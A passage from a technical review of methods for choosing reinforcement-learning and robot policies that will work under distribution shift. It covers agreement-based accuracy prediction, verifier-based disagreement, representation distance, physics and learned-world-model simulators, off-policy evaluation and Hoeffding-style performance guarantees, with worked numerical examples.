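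Φ⁻¹(agreement on shifted images) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on ordinary images) + b.

The classifiers' accuracies fell close to a line with nearly the same a and b. A developer can therefore estimate a and b from agreement alone, measure each classifier's accuracy on ordinary labelled images, and calculate its accuracy on the shifted ones.

On the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues built, the agreement line has a = 0.97 and b = −0.27. For a classifier with 80% accuracy on the original images, Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84, and 0.97 × 0.84 − 0.27 = 0.54. Since Φ(0.54) is about 0.71, the predicted accuracy is 71%. The line through the true accuracies gives 69%, so the prediction is off by two points, while assuming that accuracy stays at 80% would be off by 11.

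Baek and colleagues also refined the method to use each classifier's own agreements with the others. Its average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points on eight shifts where the linear relationship held. The error was about five points on two shifts where it did not hold, which involved images of tumour tissue from different hospitals and of wildlife from different cameras. The agreements were also scattered in those two cases, so a developer could have seen without labels that the prediction was unreliable. The method also worked when the classifiers were checkpoints from a single training run, with errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two datasets.

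The simple version does not change which candidate a developer would select. If a is positive, higher accuracy on ordinary images always gives a higher prediction, so the candidates stay in the same order. The line therefore reduces overconfidence without reducing regret. The developer can still use the agreements as a warning, because scattered agreements suggest that the ordinary ranking may not hold.

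The warning is unreliable under some shifts. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement systematically overestimates accuracy when the training data contain a misleading correlation. Classifiers that all rely on the same irrelevant feature make the same mistakes, so they agree even when they are wrong. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) proved that even in a simple class of models, whether the line appears depends on what randomness the models share and how many parameters they have. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) aimed to adapt the method to large pretrained models, but *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) concluded that the regularity does not always hold.

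### Disagreement between policies

A policy's actions affect what it sees next, so two policies can end up seeing different observations, whereas two classifiers see the same images whatever they answer. If two policies choose the same action on 99% of observations, and their disagreements are independent, they have only a 37% chance of agreeing at all 100 steps of an episode. Disagreement can also be harmless, as when one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right. A line fitted to agreement on single observations therefore may not describe returns.

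*Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea in reinforcement learning without assuming a linear relationship. Its "Karenina hypothesis" is that policies that handle a new situation correctly should act alike, while those that fail should fail in different ways.

The method needs no rewards or observations from the test tasks, only the range of values that each input might take. For each pair of policies, it calculates the largest difference between their actions anywhere in that range:

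D(π_i, π_j) = max over x in the range of d(π_i(x), π_j(x)).

To find this maximum, Amir and colleagues used a verifier, a program that can prove whether a network has any input with a given property. They repeatedly checked whether the two policies could differ by at least some amount, halving the range of possible values each time. A policy's disagreement score is its average D with the others. They discarded the quarter of the policies with the highest scores, recalculated the scores, and repeated this until the remaining policies had similar scores.

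They tried this on Cartpole, Mountain Car and Aurora, beginning each time with 16 policies that all did well in training. The last column gives the probability that a random selection of the same size would contain no poor policies:

| Task | Change at test time | Good policies | Poor policies | Kept | All good by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Much longer platform | 5 | 11 | 3 | 2% |
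| Mountain Car | Harder start, more distant goal | 12 | 4 | 5 | 18% |
| Aurora | Heavy congestion | 7 | 9 | 3 | 6% |

Every policy the method kept was good. If the three experiments are independent, this would happen by chance about once in 5,000 tries. This is the most direct evidence for any of these proxies, because training scores could not have separated the good policies from the bad ones. However, the method also discarded 13 of the 24 good policies. The experiments show that it avoids failures, but not that it finds the best candidate.

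The networks were also small, taking between two and 30 numbers as input, while a Procgen image contains more than 12,000. Even so, Cartpole required 48,000 queries to the verifier, and 12 of Aurora's 24,000 queries had not finished after 12 hours. The largest difference in the range may also occur in a situation that no rollout reaches.

A more serious problem is that policies can fail in the same way. Suppose that 15 of 16 CoinRun agents always run right and one looks for the coin. On levels where the coin has been moved, the 15 agree with each other and the good agent disagrees with all of them, so it would be among the first removed. Langosco and colleagues' agents did share such a habit. Disagreement can expose mistakes that come from the randomness of training, but not mistakes that every run learns from the same training tasks.

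### Distance between representations

A policy that takes images as input usually has an encoder, the part of the network that turns the image into a list of numbers called a representation. If a new background hardly changes the representation, the policy should act as before. One possible test is therefore to compare the representations of the same state with and without the new background.

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, derived a bound from this idea. When only the images change, it is

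|J_test − J_train| ≤ L_r · L_π · ϱ · (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ).

Here ϱ is the largest distance between the two representations of any state. L_π limits how much the action can change per unit of that distance, and L_r limits how much the reward can change per unit of change in the action. Multiplying the three gives the largest loss in one step, and the last factor adds up this loss over the steps, with discount γ. With γ = 0.99 and a long rollout, that factor is about 100, so the bound can be far larger than the real gap. The derivation also compares rewards along the same sequence of states, so it leaves out the further loss when a wrong action takes the agent to a different state.

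Lyu and colleagues then compared six training methods on simulated control tasks with new colours or with videos playing in the background. DrQ, which generalises poorly, usually had the largest representation distance. SODA, SVEA and PIE-G, which generalise well, had small distances on most tasks.

On a task where a simulated figure has to stand up, the order reversed in two of three conditions, where DrQ had a smaller representation distance than SVEA and PIE-G but, by Lyu and colleagues' account, a larger generalisation gap. This happened because each encoder has its own scale. If one encoder's output is multiplied by ten and the weights applied to it are divided by ten, the policy acts exactly as before, but the representation distance is ten times larger. A small distance also changes some policies' actions more than others'. On a walking task with the changed images, the largest ratio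 of squared action change to squared representation change was 24 for DrQ and 7.8 for PIE-G.

Lyu and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much a policy's actions change when the background changes instead, because this is in the same units for every policy. The measure also matched the scores in an exceptional case, the standing task with the easier videos, where DrQ's actions changed less than SVEA's and DrQ scored higher (873 against 795). *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this choice by proving that an upper bound on the difference in a policy's return between two environments grows with the divergence between its action probabilities in them.

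Both measures concern the gap between training and test scores, so a policy can do well on them and still have a low test score. For example, a policy that ignores its observations gets a perfect deviation of zero. Stable actions are also desirable only if the right action has stayed the same. If the floor becomes slippery but looks no different, a walking robot may fall even though its policy's deviation is zero.

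Comparing the same state under two appearances normally requires a simulator, but generative image editing can sometimes replace it. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, took photographs from a robot's usual workspace and had an image model add a person, change the lighting or recolour the table. For each edited image, they measured the distance between its representation and those of the most similar training images. They called an image anomalous if this distance exceeded a threshold, and predicted that

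success rate = 1 − share of anomalous images.

They set each policy's threshold so that the formula gives the policy's actual success rate in ordinary conditions. For a policy that usually succeeds 65% of the time, about 35% of ordinary images count as anomalous. If 60% of images under blue light count as anomalous, the predicted success rate under that light is 40%. Because the threshold comes from the policy's own distances, the scale of its encoder no longer affects the prediction.

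Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions with more than 500 trials of two imitation-trained grasping policies under 12 changed conditions. The rank correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, and the average errors were 10 and 19 percentage points, respectively. With about 20 trials per condition, chance alone can produce errors of around ten points. For one of the policies, the method correctly predicted that changing the table's height by a few centimetres would lower the success rate far more than having a person stand nearby. The height change reduced that policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%.

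These correlations come from ranking conditions for one policy, which helps in deciding where to use that policy or what data to collect next. Choosing a policy means ranking candidates under one condition, and two candidates are too few to test whether the method can do that. The method is also limited to changes that a camera can see, so it would miss an object that has become heavier.

### Why a good correlation can pick the wrong policy

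Researchers usually judge a proxy by its correlation with test performance over a whole set of policies, but selection depends on the quality of the one policy that the proxy ranks first. Suppose a proxy ranks ten policies perfectly except that it moves the third best to the top. Its rank correlation with test performance is 0.96, but if the best policy succeeds 90% of the time and the third best 60%, choosing the proxy's top policy gives a regret of 30 percentage points. A proxy that put the best policy first and the other nine in reverse order would have a rank correlation of −0.45 and zero regret.

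The robot results include milder mismatches between rank correlation and regret. When the size of the action network varied, plain error and critical-interval error had the same rank correlation, −0.70, but plain error had a regret of 2.9 points, compared with zero for critical-interval error. Under new appearances, plain error had a slightly better correlation but nine times the regret.

Correlation also depends on how different the candidates are. Take a proxy whose predictions have a random error with a standard deviation of 7 points. Among policies whose true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, its correlation with the truth is

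20 / √(20² + 7²) = 0.94.

Among finalists whose test scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the same proxy has a correlation of 0.39 with those scores. It orders two policies correctly 98% of the time if their scores are 20 points apart, but only 62% of the time if they are 3 points apart.

Choosing the worse of two policies matters little if they perform similarly in the test, since regret can't exceed the difference between them. The serious mistakes involve policies that are close in training but far apart in the test, like Bai and colleagues' two policies, which were 0.2 points apart with the original harness and 10.5 apart with new ones. A high correlation over a mix of strong and weak policies doesn't show that a proxy can separate such a pair. Amir and colleagues used a better design, removing every policy with a poor training score before they started.

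Regret is also an imperfect test, because it depends on a single choice and on noisy test scores. With the 20 equally good policies from the earlier example and 50 test rollouts each, any proxy would appear to have a regret of about 12 points on average, because luck raises the best measured score. Repeating the selection on many subsets of the candidates makes the estimate less dependent on one choice. To remove the bias from luck, the researcher has to identify the best policy with one set of rollouts and measure its lead over the chosen policy with another.

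## Can simulators or logged data stand in for the test tasks?

A simulator runs the policy on an imitation of the test tasks, which may be inaccurate. Logged data come from real tasks, but they record what some other policy did there, so they may contain little information about the candidate policy.

### Measuring agreement with reality

To check a simulator for robots, researchers run the same N policies in simulation and on a real robot. Let S_i be policy i's simulated success rate and R_i its real one. The usual first measure is the Pearson correlation between the two. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out that it penalises a simulator that orders the policies correctly but not along a straight line. Rank correlation avoids this, but it ignores how far apart the misordered policies are. Li and colleagues therefore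 proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weights each mistake by its size:

V(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise;

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j V(i, j).

Suppose three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 20% of the time on the real robot, and 70%, 75% and 30% of the time in simulation. The simulator ranks the second policy above the first, so each of those two has a worst violation of 0.10, the difference between their real success rates. The third has none, so the MMRV is the mean of 0.10, 0.10 and 0, which is 0.067. The Pearson correlation is 0.97, but a developer who picks the policy with the highest simulated score gets one that succeeds 80% of the time on the real robot instead of 90%.

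MMRV also bounds selection regret. If the developer picks the wrong policy, the simulator has misordered that policy and the best one, so each has a violation at least as large as the regret. Unless there are ties, regret is therefore at most N × MMRV / 2, which is 0.10 in this example. Neither correlation nor MMRV detects inflated scores. A simulator that adds 20 points to every policy's score has a correlation of 1 and an MMRV of zero.

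### Physics simulators

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a room with cardboard obstacles and rebuilt it in Habitat, a navigation simulator. Nine policies steered a small wheeled robot to given coordinates, 405 times in the real room and 405 times in the simulation. With the simulator settings used in a 2019 public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely.

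One reason was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them. Policies had learned to use this to cut corners, but a real robot stops when it touches a wall. Turning sliding off raised the correlation to 0.84. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and simulated movement noise and chose the one that agreed best with the real scores of the same nine policies, so the agreement would probably be lower for new policies.

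Their results also show which policy each simulator would have selected. The scores measure path efficiency. A run scores 1 if the robot reaches the goal by the shortest path, less if the robot takes a detour, and 0 if the robot fails to reach the goal.

| Simulated test | Chosen policy, simulated score | Chosen policy, real score | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the room, sliding on | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0 |
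| Copy of the room, sliding off | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Other buildings, sliding on | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Other buildings, sliding off | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.15 |

The best policy scored highest in the first simulator, but only narrowly. Two other policies scored 0.80 there and about 0.6 in reality. The last simulator had better physics, but the policy that scored highest in it was a worse choice, because the policies were tested in different buildings. This is a single choice among nine policies, so the result may be due to chance, but it shows that better physics does not guarantee a better choice if the simulated tasks differ from the real ones.

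Li and colleagues worked with robot arms, using policies trained on real data. For their simulator, SIMPLER, they adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it reproduced recorded movements. They also put photographs of the real scene in the background and copied real textures onto the objects and the arm. These are the averages for six policies on three kinds of task:

| Proxy | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
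|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out demonstrations | 0.31 | 0.375 |
| Simulation with randomised appearance | 0.78 | 0.143 |
| Simulation matched to the real scene | 0.92 | 0.056 |

The first row shows the kind of plain error that *Critical Interval MSE* later tried to improve on. The six candidates were easy to tell apart partly because they included both a fully trained policy and a version of it from the beginning of training. On the task of moving one object near another, the matched simulation had an MMRV of 0.111. With six policies, that MMRV allows a selection regret of up to 33 points.

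SIMPLER also predicted the effect of a shift before anyone had tried it on the real robot. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base was very sensitive to the texture of the robot's arm, with a success rate of 0% for an untuned texture and 29% for one of the tuned ones. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was again more sensitive than RT-1-X.

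More recent physics simulators can rank policies well and still get their scores wrong. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with results on 752 real picking tasks from RoboArena, a benchmark that compares general-purpose policies on real robots. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy scored 9 to 31 points higher in simulation than in reality. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real bin was lighter and easier to knock away. *SO-101 Bench* concludes that comparisons between policies still transfer, but this may not hold for policies with similar scores, because the simulator's bias differs by up to 22 points between policies and can reverse any smaller difference.

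Simulators can also underestimate real performance. In *GSWorld* (2025), two policies succeeded in 50% and 55% of real attempts but only 41% and 43.5% of simulated ones. A developer therefore can't correct for overestimates by subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score.

A simulator may predict real performance on one measure but not on another. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies in simulation and on a real arm, with 30 rollouts in each of twelve combinations of policy and condition. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success but 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. The same kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as knocking over an object before opening a drawer, appeared in both settings, but the simulator did not predict how often they would happen on the real arm.

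### Learned world models

Building a physics simulator for every new scene takes a lot of work, so many researchers now use world models instead. These are neural networks, often adapted from video generators, that predict what a robot's cameras will see after each action. The policy starts from a real image and chooses an action. The world model generates the next images, the policy responds to those, and the process repeats. A person or another AI model then watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

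Results from a world model can agree very closely with real ones. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) generated 4,186 rollouts for eight policies and found a correlation of 0.989 between the policies' results in these rollouts and in RoboArena. The evaluation took 100 hours on one type of graphics processor. An AI judge scored the progress in each video from 0 to 5, because a pass-or-fail score would count the world model's errors, such as making an object disappear, as failures of the policy.

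*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.983, for six policies. Its MMRV of 0.002 implies a selection regret of less than one point. However, its world model replayed the actions that each policy had already taken on the real robot, so the policies could not react to the generated images. The actions themselves can also reveal the outcome, for example when a robot misses an object and reaches for it again. Recording these actions requires running the real test first.

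Not all world models' results correlate highly with real ones. On twelve combinations of policy and task, *ProWorld* (2026) had a correlation of 0.95 with real success rates, while two other world models had 0.33 and 0.67. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator. The corner-cutting robots in Habitat exploited such a flaw.

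A world model is useful for selecting policies under a shift only if its results agree with real results in scenes unlike those it learned from. Many studies do not test this. For example, *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between simulated and real performance on four tasks, but drew the starting scenes from the simulator's training distribution.

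*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) did test new scenes. The team used an image editor to change the background, add a toy as a distraction or replace the object the robot had to handle, then reproduced the edited scenes in the real world. For the team's strongest policy, the world model correctly predicted that distractions would lower its success rate the least and new objects the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these conditions was 0.86.

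Besides ranking conditions for one policy, the team compared five policies within each condition. Predicted success correlated strongly with real success for new backgrounds and distractions. With new objects, all five policies did badly, which made them hard to rank. The rollouts lasted only eight seconds and people scored the videos, so the results don't show that the method works for long tasks or without human judges. The world model also predicted lower success rates than the policies achieved.

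One advantage of generated scenes is that the policy can't damage real objects. In one scene, a policy closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The policy did the same when the team reproduced the scene with real props.

### Why failed attempts can look successful

World models more often err towards optimism. Robot demonstrations mostly show people succeeding, so the training data contain few dropped objects and missed grasps. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GroundedDream* that a model trained on such data can become too optimistic when a policy departs from the demonstrations. *MiraBench* (2026) gave three video models prompts altered so that the attempt should fail. One model still showed a success in 60% of its videos, another in 38%, and the third in none. Each figure comes from about 30 videos.

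Optimism of this kind does not affect all policies equally. *ProWorld* fitted a line to its results with and without failed attempts in the training data. With success rates in percent, the lines were:

without failures: predicted = 0.76 × real + 18.4;

with failures: predicted = 0.82 × real + 10.5.

For a policy with a real success rate of 10%, the first line predicts 26% and the second predicts 19%. For a policy with a real success rate of 90%, they predict 87% and 84%. The predictions are too high for the weak policy and too low for the strong one, so the difference between the two shrinks from 80 percentage points to 61 on the first line and 65 on the second. Both lines keep the policies in the same order, but noise can more easily reverse a smaller difference.

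*DreamTrue* (2026) found the same pattern when it compared generated videos with a physics simulator instead of a real robot. Its baseline model often generated videos that showed the task completed after a failed grasp. Further training to make the videos follow the robot's actions reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points. *GroundedDream* added a second network that compares generated rollouts with recorded ones. With this network, its world model ranked a failed action sequence above a successful one 15% of the time, down from 29%.

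Errors also build up, because each generated image becomes the starting point for the next. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied episodes of 20 to 30 generated segments each. People scored how well each episode matched the real outcome, and the study checked which automatic measures of video quality predicted those scores. Background stability correlated negatively with them (−0.45), since a completely still video has a stable background but shows no effect of any action.

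Ma and colleagues conclude that following the robot's actions over a long rollout matters more than short-term realism. Their correlations only partly support this, because measures of visual fidelity were the best predictors as a group, at 0.78. But the human scores were partly based on how good the videos looked, so some of that correlation comes from the scoring method.

The real results used for comparison are sometimes imprecise too. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared its world model with five real rollouts for each policy and task. A success rate over five attempts can have a standard error of 22 percentage points, so it is hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from the world model or from chance in the real rollouts.

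### When the simulated test looks like training

A perfect simulator of the wrong conditions would still mislead a developer. LIBERO is a popular simulated benchmark for robot arms, and its usual test closely resembles its training tasks. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 policies on eight of its tasks, first as usual and then with 42 kinds of change. Static changes, such as a different camera position, are in place before the rollout begins. Runtime changes happen during it, as when the target object moves while the robot is reaching for it. These are some of the average success rates, in percent:

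| Policy | Usual test | Static changes | Runtime changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |

A developer who chose by the usual test would pick LingBot-VA. The test works well for ranking here, with a selection regret of 2.5 points under static changes and zero under runtime changes, but overconfidence would be about 30 and 17 points, respectively. Without LingBot-VA, the developer would pick FastWAM, and regret would be 15.3 points under static changes and 6.8 under runtime changes. FastWAM did especially badly with static changes to its observations, succeeding 5% of the time, compared with 71% for Cosmos Policy.

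The usual test can separate weak policies from strong ones, but it helps little in choosing among the strongest. Over all 17 policies, the rank correlation between the usual test and the shifted tests is about 0.77 for static changes and 0.93 for runtime changes. Among the seven policies that scored at least 93% in the usual test, the correlations are only 0.11 and 0.39.

Some failures suggest why. High-scoring policies made the usual grasping motion even after the target object was removed, and followed nearly the same path when the instruction was meaningless. Policies that do this can still score well on the usual test because the object is always there and in a familiar place.

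Testing a policy on one form of a change doesn't show how it will handle another. LingBot-VA succeeded 57% of the time when the target location for the object was changed before the rollout, but 29% when it moved during the rollout. With camera changes, it succeeded 6% of the time when the change was made before the rollout and 61% when it happened during the rollout.

### Estimating a policy's return from logs

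For some tasks there is no good simulator but there are many records, such as the treatment histories of hospital patients. Off-policy evaluation uses records of one policy's decisions to estimate how well another would have done. Let μ be the policy that produced the logs and π the candidate. Under π, a rollout τ with return G(τ) has probability

p_π(τ) = p(s_0) Π_t π(a_t | s_t) p(s_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t).

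Its probability under μ is the same with μ in place of π. The candidate's expected return is therefore

J(π) = Σ_τ p_π(τ) G(τ) = Σ_τ p_μ(τ) · [p_π(τ) / p_μ(τ)] · G(τ).

The probabilities of the starting state, next states and rewards appear in both the top and bottom of the fraction, so they cancel. This leaves a weight that depends only on the two policies:

w(τ) = Π_t π(a_t | s_t) / μ(a_t | s_t).

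The importance-sampling estimate is the average of w(τ) G(τ) over the logged rollouts. It is correct on average if μ has some chance of taking every action that π might take. The developer needs to know how likely each policy was to take each action, but not how the environment works.

The weakness of this estimate is its high variance. Suppose μ picks between two actions with equal probability for ten steps, and π always makes a fixed choice in each state. A logged episode matches all ten of π's choices with probability 1/2¹⁰, or one in 1,024. Matching episodes get a weight of 1,024 and all others get zero. With 1,000 logged episodes, there is a 38% chance that none match, which makes the estimate zero however good π is.

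If π succeeds 70% of the time, the estimate from 1,000 logged episodes has a standard error of about 0.85. Matching the precision of 50 real rollouts of π would take around 170,000 logged episodes. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate makes the error worse. If 20 such policies each favour a different sequence of actions, the highest estimate will be about 2.6 on average, even though a success rate can't exceed 1.

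Logs are far more useful when the candidate resembles the logging policy. If π also chooses randomly but takes one action 60% of the time, the average squared weight is only 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.5, instead of 1,024. The 1,000 episodes then give an estimate roughly as precise as 675 rollouts of π would.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, so the estimate becomes the average return of the matching episodes. It can't exceed the largest return in the logs, but it is undefined if no episode matches. Another method, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), trains a function q(s, a) to predict the return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. It repeatedly adjusts q(s, a) towards the logged reward plus q's prediction for the next state. FQE can combine pieces of different episodes, so no single episode has to match throughout. However, the logs must cover the situations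 π would reach, and q must be flexible enough to represent π's true returns.

### Why one split of the data is not enough

A developer who has only logged data must use it both to train policies and to compare them. The simplest way is to train on one half and evaluate on the other. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2022) shows that the result can depend heavily on which episodes end up in which half.

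Suppose only four of 200 logged episodes have a high return. If the developer randomly splits the episodes into equal training and validation halves, all four land in the same half about 12% of the time. Then either no algorithm can learn from them, because they are all in the validation half, or the developer can't recognise a policy that has learned from them, because they are all in the training half. Nie and colleagues prove that in some cases like this, a developer who uses a single split has a substantial probability of picking the wrong algorithm, but one who averages over enough splits will pick the right one.

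Their method splits the data in half at random several times, trains every combination of algorithm and hyperparameters on each training half, and averages the validation estimates. It then retrains the winning combination on all the data. The table compares five random splits with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and validates on each in turn. The figures are the true returns of the final policies:

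| Task | Five-fold cross-validation | Five random splits | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating sepsis (simulated), 1,000 patients | −1.92 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
| Moving an object with a robot (Transport) | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Hopping robot, medium and expert data | 2,530 | 3,658 | 3,658 |

In the sepsis task, five random splits reduced selection regret from about 9.8 to 1.1. Cross-validation did badly because each validation set contained only a fifth of the patients, too few for a reliable estimate. A single split did worst of the methods compared. With 5,000 patients, repeated splitting had a smaller advantage.

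Repeatedly splitting the logged data helps with regret more than with overconfidence. The final policy is trained on all the data, so no unused episodes remain for estimating its return. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Selection can be as hard as evaluation

In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) prove that, in the worst case, choosing the best policy is no easier than estimating every policy's return. They do this by showing how to turn any good selection method into one that estimates returns.

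A policy selection method can also be used to estimate the return of a policy π in a task. The evaluator adds a choice at the start of the task between an option that gives a known reward r and ends the episode, and one that enters the original task. The method then selects between a policy that takes r and one that enters the task and follows π. If it selects the second, π's return is probably above r. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a binary search over r, starting at 0.5, locates π's return to within about 0.001 after ten selections, if the selections are correct.

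Selecting a policy can require an enormous amount of logged data in some cases. Evaluation is known to require that much, and if selection needed only a little data, evaluation would too. Liu and colleagues show that the number of logged episodes needed for selection can grow in proportion to A^(H−1)/ε², where A is the number of actions, H the number of steps and ε the acceptable regret. With two actions, A^(H−1) is 512 for ten steps and over 500 trillion for 50 steps. This is a worst case, and selection is easy when, for example, all the candidates are equally good.

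Liu and colleagues also propose a method for easier cases, called Identifiable Bellman Error Selection (IBES). It applies to policies that come with a function q(s, a) predicting the return from each action. For a perfect q, the prediction should equal the reward plus the best prediction in the next state, on average. The difference in one logged step is

δ = r + max_a′ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a).

Averaging δ² would penalise a correct q whenever rewards or next states are random, so IBES trains another network, g(s, a), to predict δ, and scores q by the average of 2gδ − g². If g has learned the average δ for each state and action, this score equals the average of g², which leaves out the random variation in δ. IBES picks the q with the lowest score. IBES can use held-out logs to choose the size of g, a practical advantage over FQE, whose settings are harder to choose without testing policies in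 the environment.

The method needs at least one candidate's q to be nearly perfect, which is a stronger requirement than FQE's. Multiplying a perfect q by 100 leaves the policy's choices unchanged but gives that q a very poor score. IBES could then prefer a slightly noisy q that leads to worse actions, even with unlimited data.

On two small control tasks and randomised versions of them, IBES often did better than FQE when there were few logs. Using FQE to choose ten finalists and IBES to choose among them worked consistently well. On logs from the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, neither method nor the combination consistently beat choosing a policy at random. In one Breakout experiment, IBES tended to pick policies with little training, probably because those policies made small predictions with small errors.

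### Logs from one set of tasks

All these estimators assume that the candidate will face the same environment that produced the logs. In importance sampling, this is why the environment's probabilities cancel. If the test environment has different probabilities p′, the correct weight is

w(τ) · [p′(s_0) / p(s_0)] · Π_t [p′(s_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t) / p(s_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t)].

The logs contain no information about p′. FQE and IBES learn from logged rewards and next states, so they have the same limitation. These methods correct for a change of policy but not for a change of task. If every logged maze has its cheese in the top-left corner, they will give a high estimate to a mouse that always runs there, wherever the cheese is in the test mazes.

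With further assumptions, a developer can use the logs to estimate how a policy will perform under some shifts. Suppose the cheese was in the corner in 95% of the logged mazes but will be there in only half of the test mazes. If the mazes of each kind are otherwise unchanged, the developer can multiply the weight of each logged corner maze by 0.50/0.95 and that of every other maze by 0.50/0.05. A policy that always succeeds in corner mazes and succeeds 10% of the time in the others then has an estimated success rate of 55%, instead of 95.5% without reweighting. The developer has to know the test proportions, and the logs must contain enough non-corner mazes to give a reliable average, since these now carry half the weight. If the logs contain none, the developer needs a simulator that can produce them or trials in real ones.

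## What can be guaranteed about performance on unseen tasks?

Simulators, logs and proxies give estimates that can be wrong by an unknown amount. A statistical guarantee limits the error. For example, a developer might obtain a lower bound of 0.74 on a policy's average performance on new tasks, using a procedure whose bounds are wrong at most 10% of the time. Such a guarantee is possible for any policy, including a neural network nobody understands, but it requires a set of tasks that played no part in producing the policy and that come from the same distribution as the test tasks.

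### Training on some tasks and certifying on others

Kostas, Chandak and colleagues (2021), in *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed several algorithms of this kind. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Split the available tasks at random into training tasks and safety tasks.
2. Train a policy on the training tasks only.
3. Run the policy on the safety tasks and compute a lower bound on its average performance over the whole distribution.
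4. If the bound reaches the required level, return the policy. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

A simple choice for step 3 is Hoeffding's inequality. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the policy averages Ĵ(π) on n safety tasks, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

J_D(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

If a policy averages 0.85 on 100 safety tasks, the margin at 90% confidence (δ = 0.1) is √(2.303/200) ≈ 0.107, so the guaranteed average is about 0.74. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the training algorithm. Memorising the training tasks doesn't raise the guaranteed average, because the policy was not trained on the safety tasks.

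*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that learns from logged data and sometimes returns no policy. The user sets a minimum performance and an error rate, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum is at most the error rate.

"No solution found" means that the evidence is weak, not that there is evidence the policy is bad. Suppose the developer requires an average success rate of 0.75 and the policy's true rate is 0.85. With 100 safety tasks, the policy must succeed on at least 86 to pass, which happens a little less than half the time. With 200 tasks, it passes about 80% of the time.

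### Why the policy must come first

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the safety scores are independent draws whose expected value is the policy's true performance. This assumption fails once the developer uses the scores to shape the policy. In the extreme case of the mouse at the fork, the mouse averaged 1 over 100 validation mazes after the developer had adjusted its choices one wall colour at a time. The formula would then guarantee an average of at least 0.89, but the mouse's true average is 1/2.

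Choosing among finished policies causes a milder version of the same problem. If 20 policies each have a bound that is false 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one bound is false 88% of the time. The policy with the highest score is also the most likely to have a false bound, because luck is most likely to have raised its score.

The standard correction is the union bound, which uses the fact that the probability of any error is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. With N candidates, the developer allows each an error rate of δ/N, and then all N bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

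J_D(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − √( ln(N/δ) / (2n) ).

For 20 candidates and 100 shared safety tasks, the margin grows from 0.107 to 0.163, so a winning score of 0.85 guarantees about 0.69. The margin depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, and even 1,000 candidates would leave a guarantee of 0.64. The guarantee holds only if the candidates exist before anyone looks at the safety scores. The correction doesn't cover a developer who gets "no solution found", changes the training method and tries again on the same tasks.

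A developer could instead choose the policy on 50 of the tasks and certify it on the other 50. The margin would then be 0.15, slightly smaller than with the union bound, but the choice would be based on half as many tasks.

These bounds limit overconfidence much better than they limit selection regret. To limit regret, the developer needs upper bounds on the other candidates as well as a lower bound on the winner. With 20 candidates, the two-sided margin is √(ln(400)/200) ≈ 0.17. The best candidate could be that much better than its score and the winner that much worse, so the bounds guarantee only that regret is at most 0.35.

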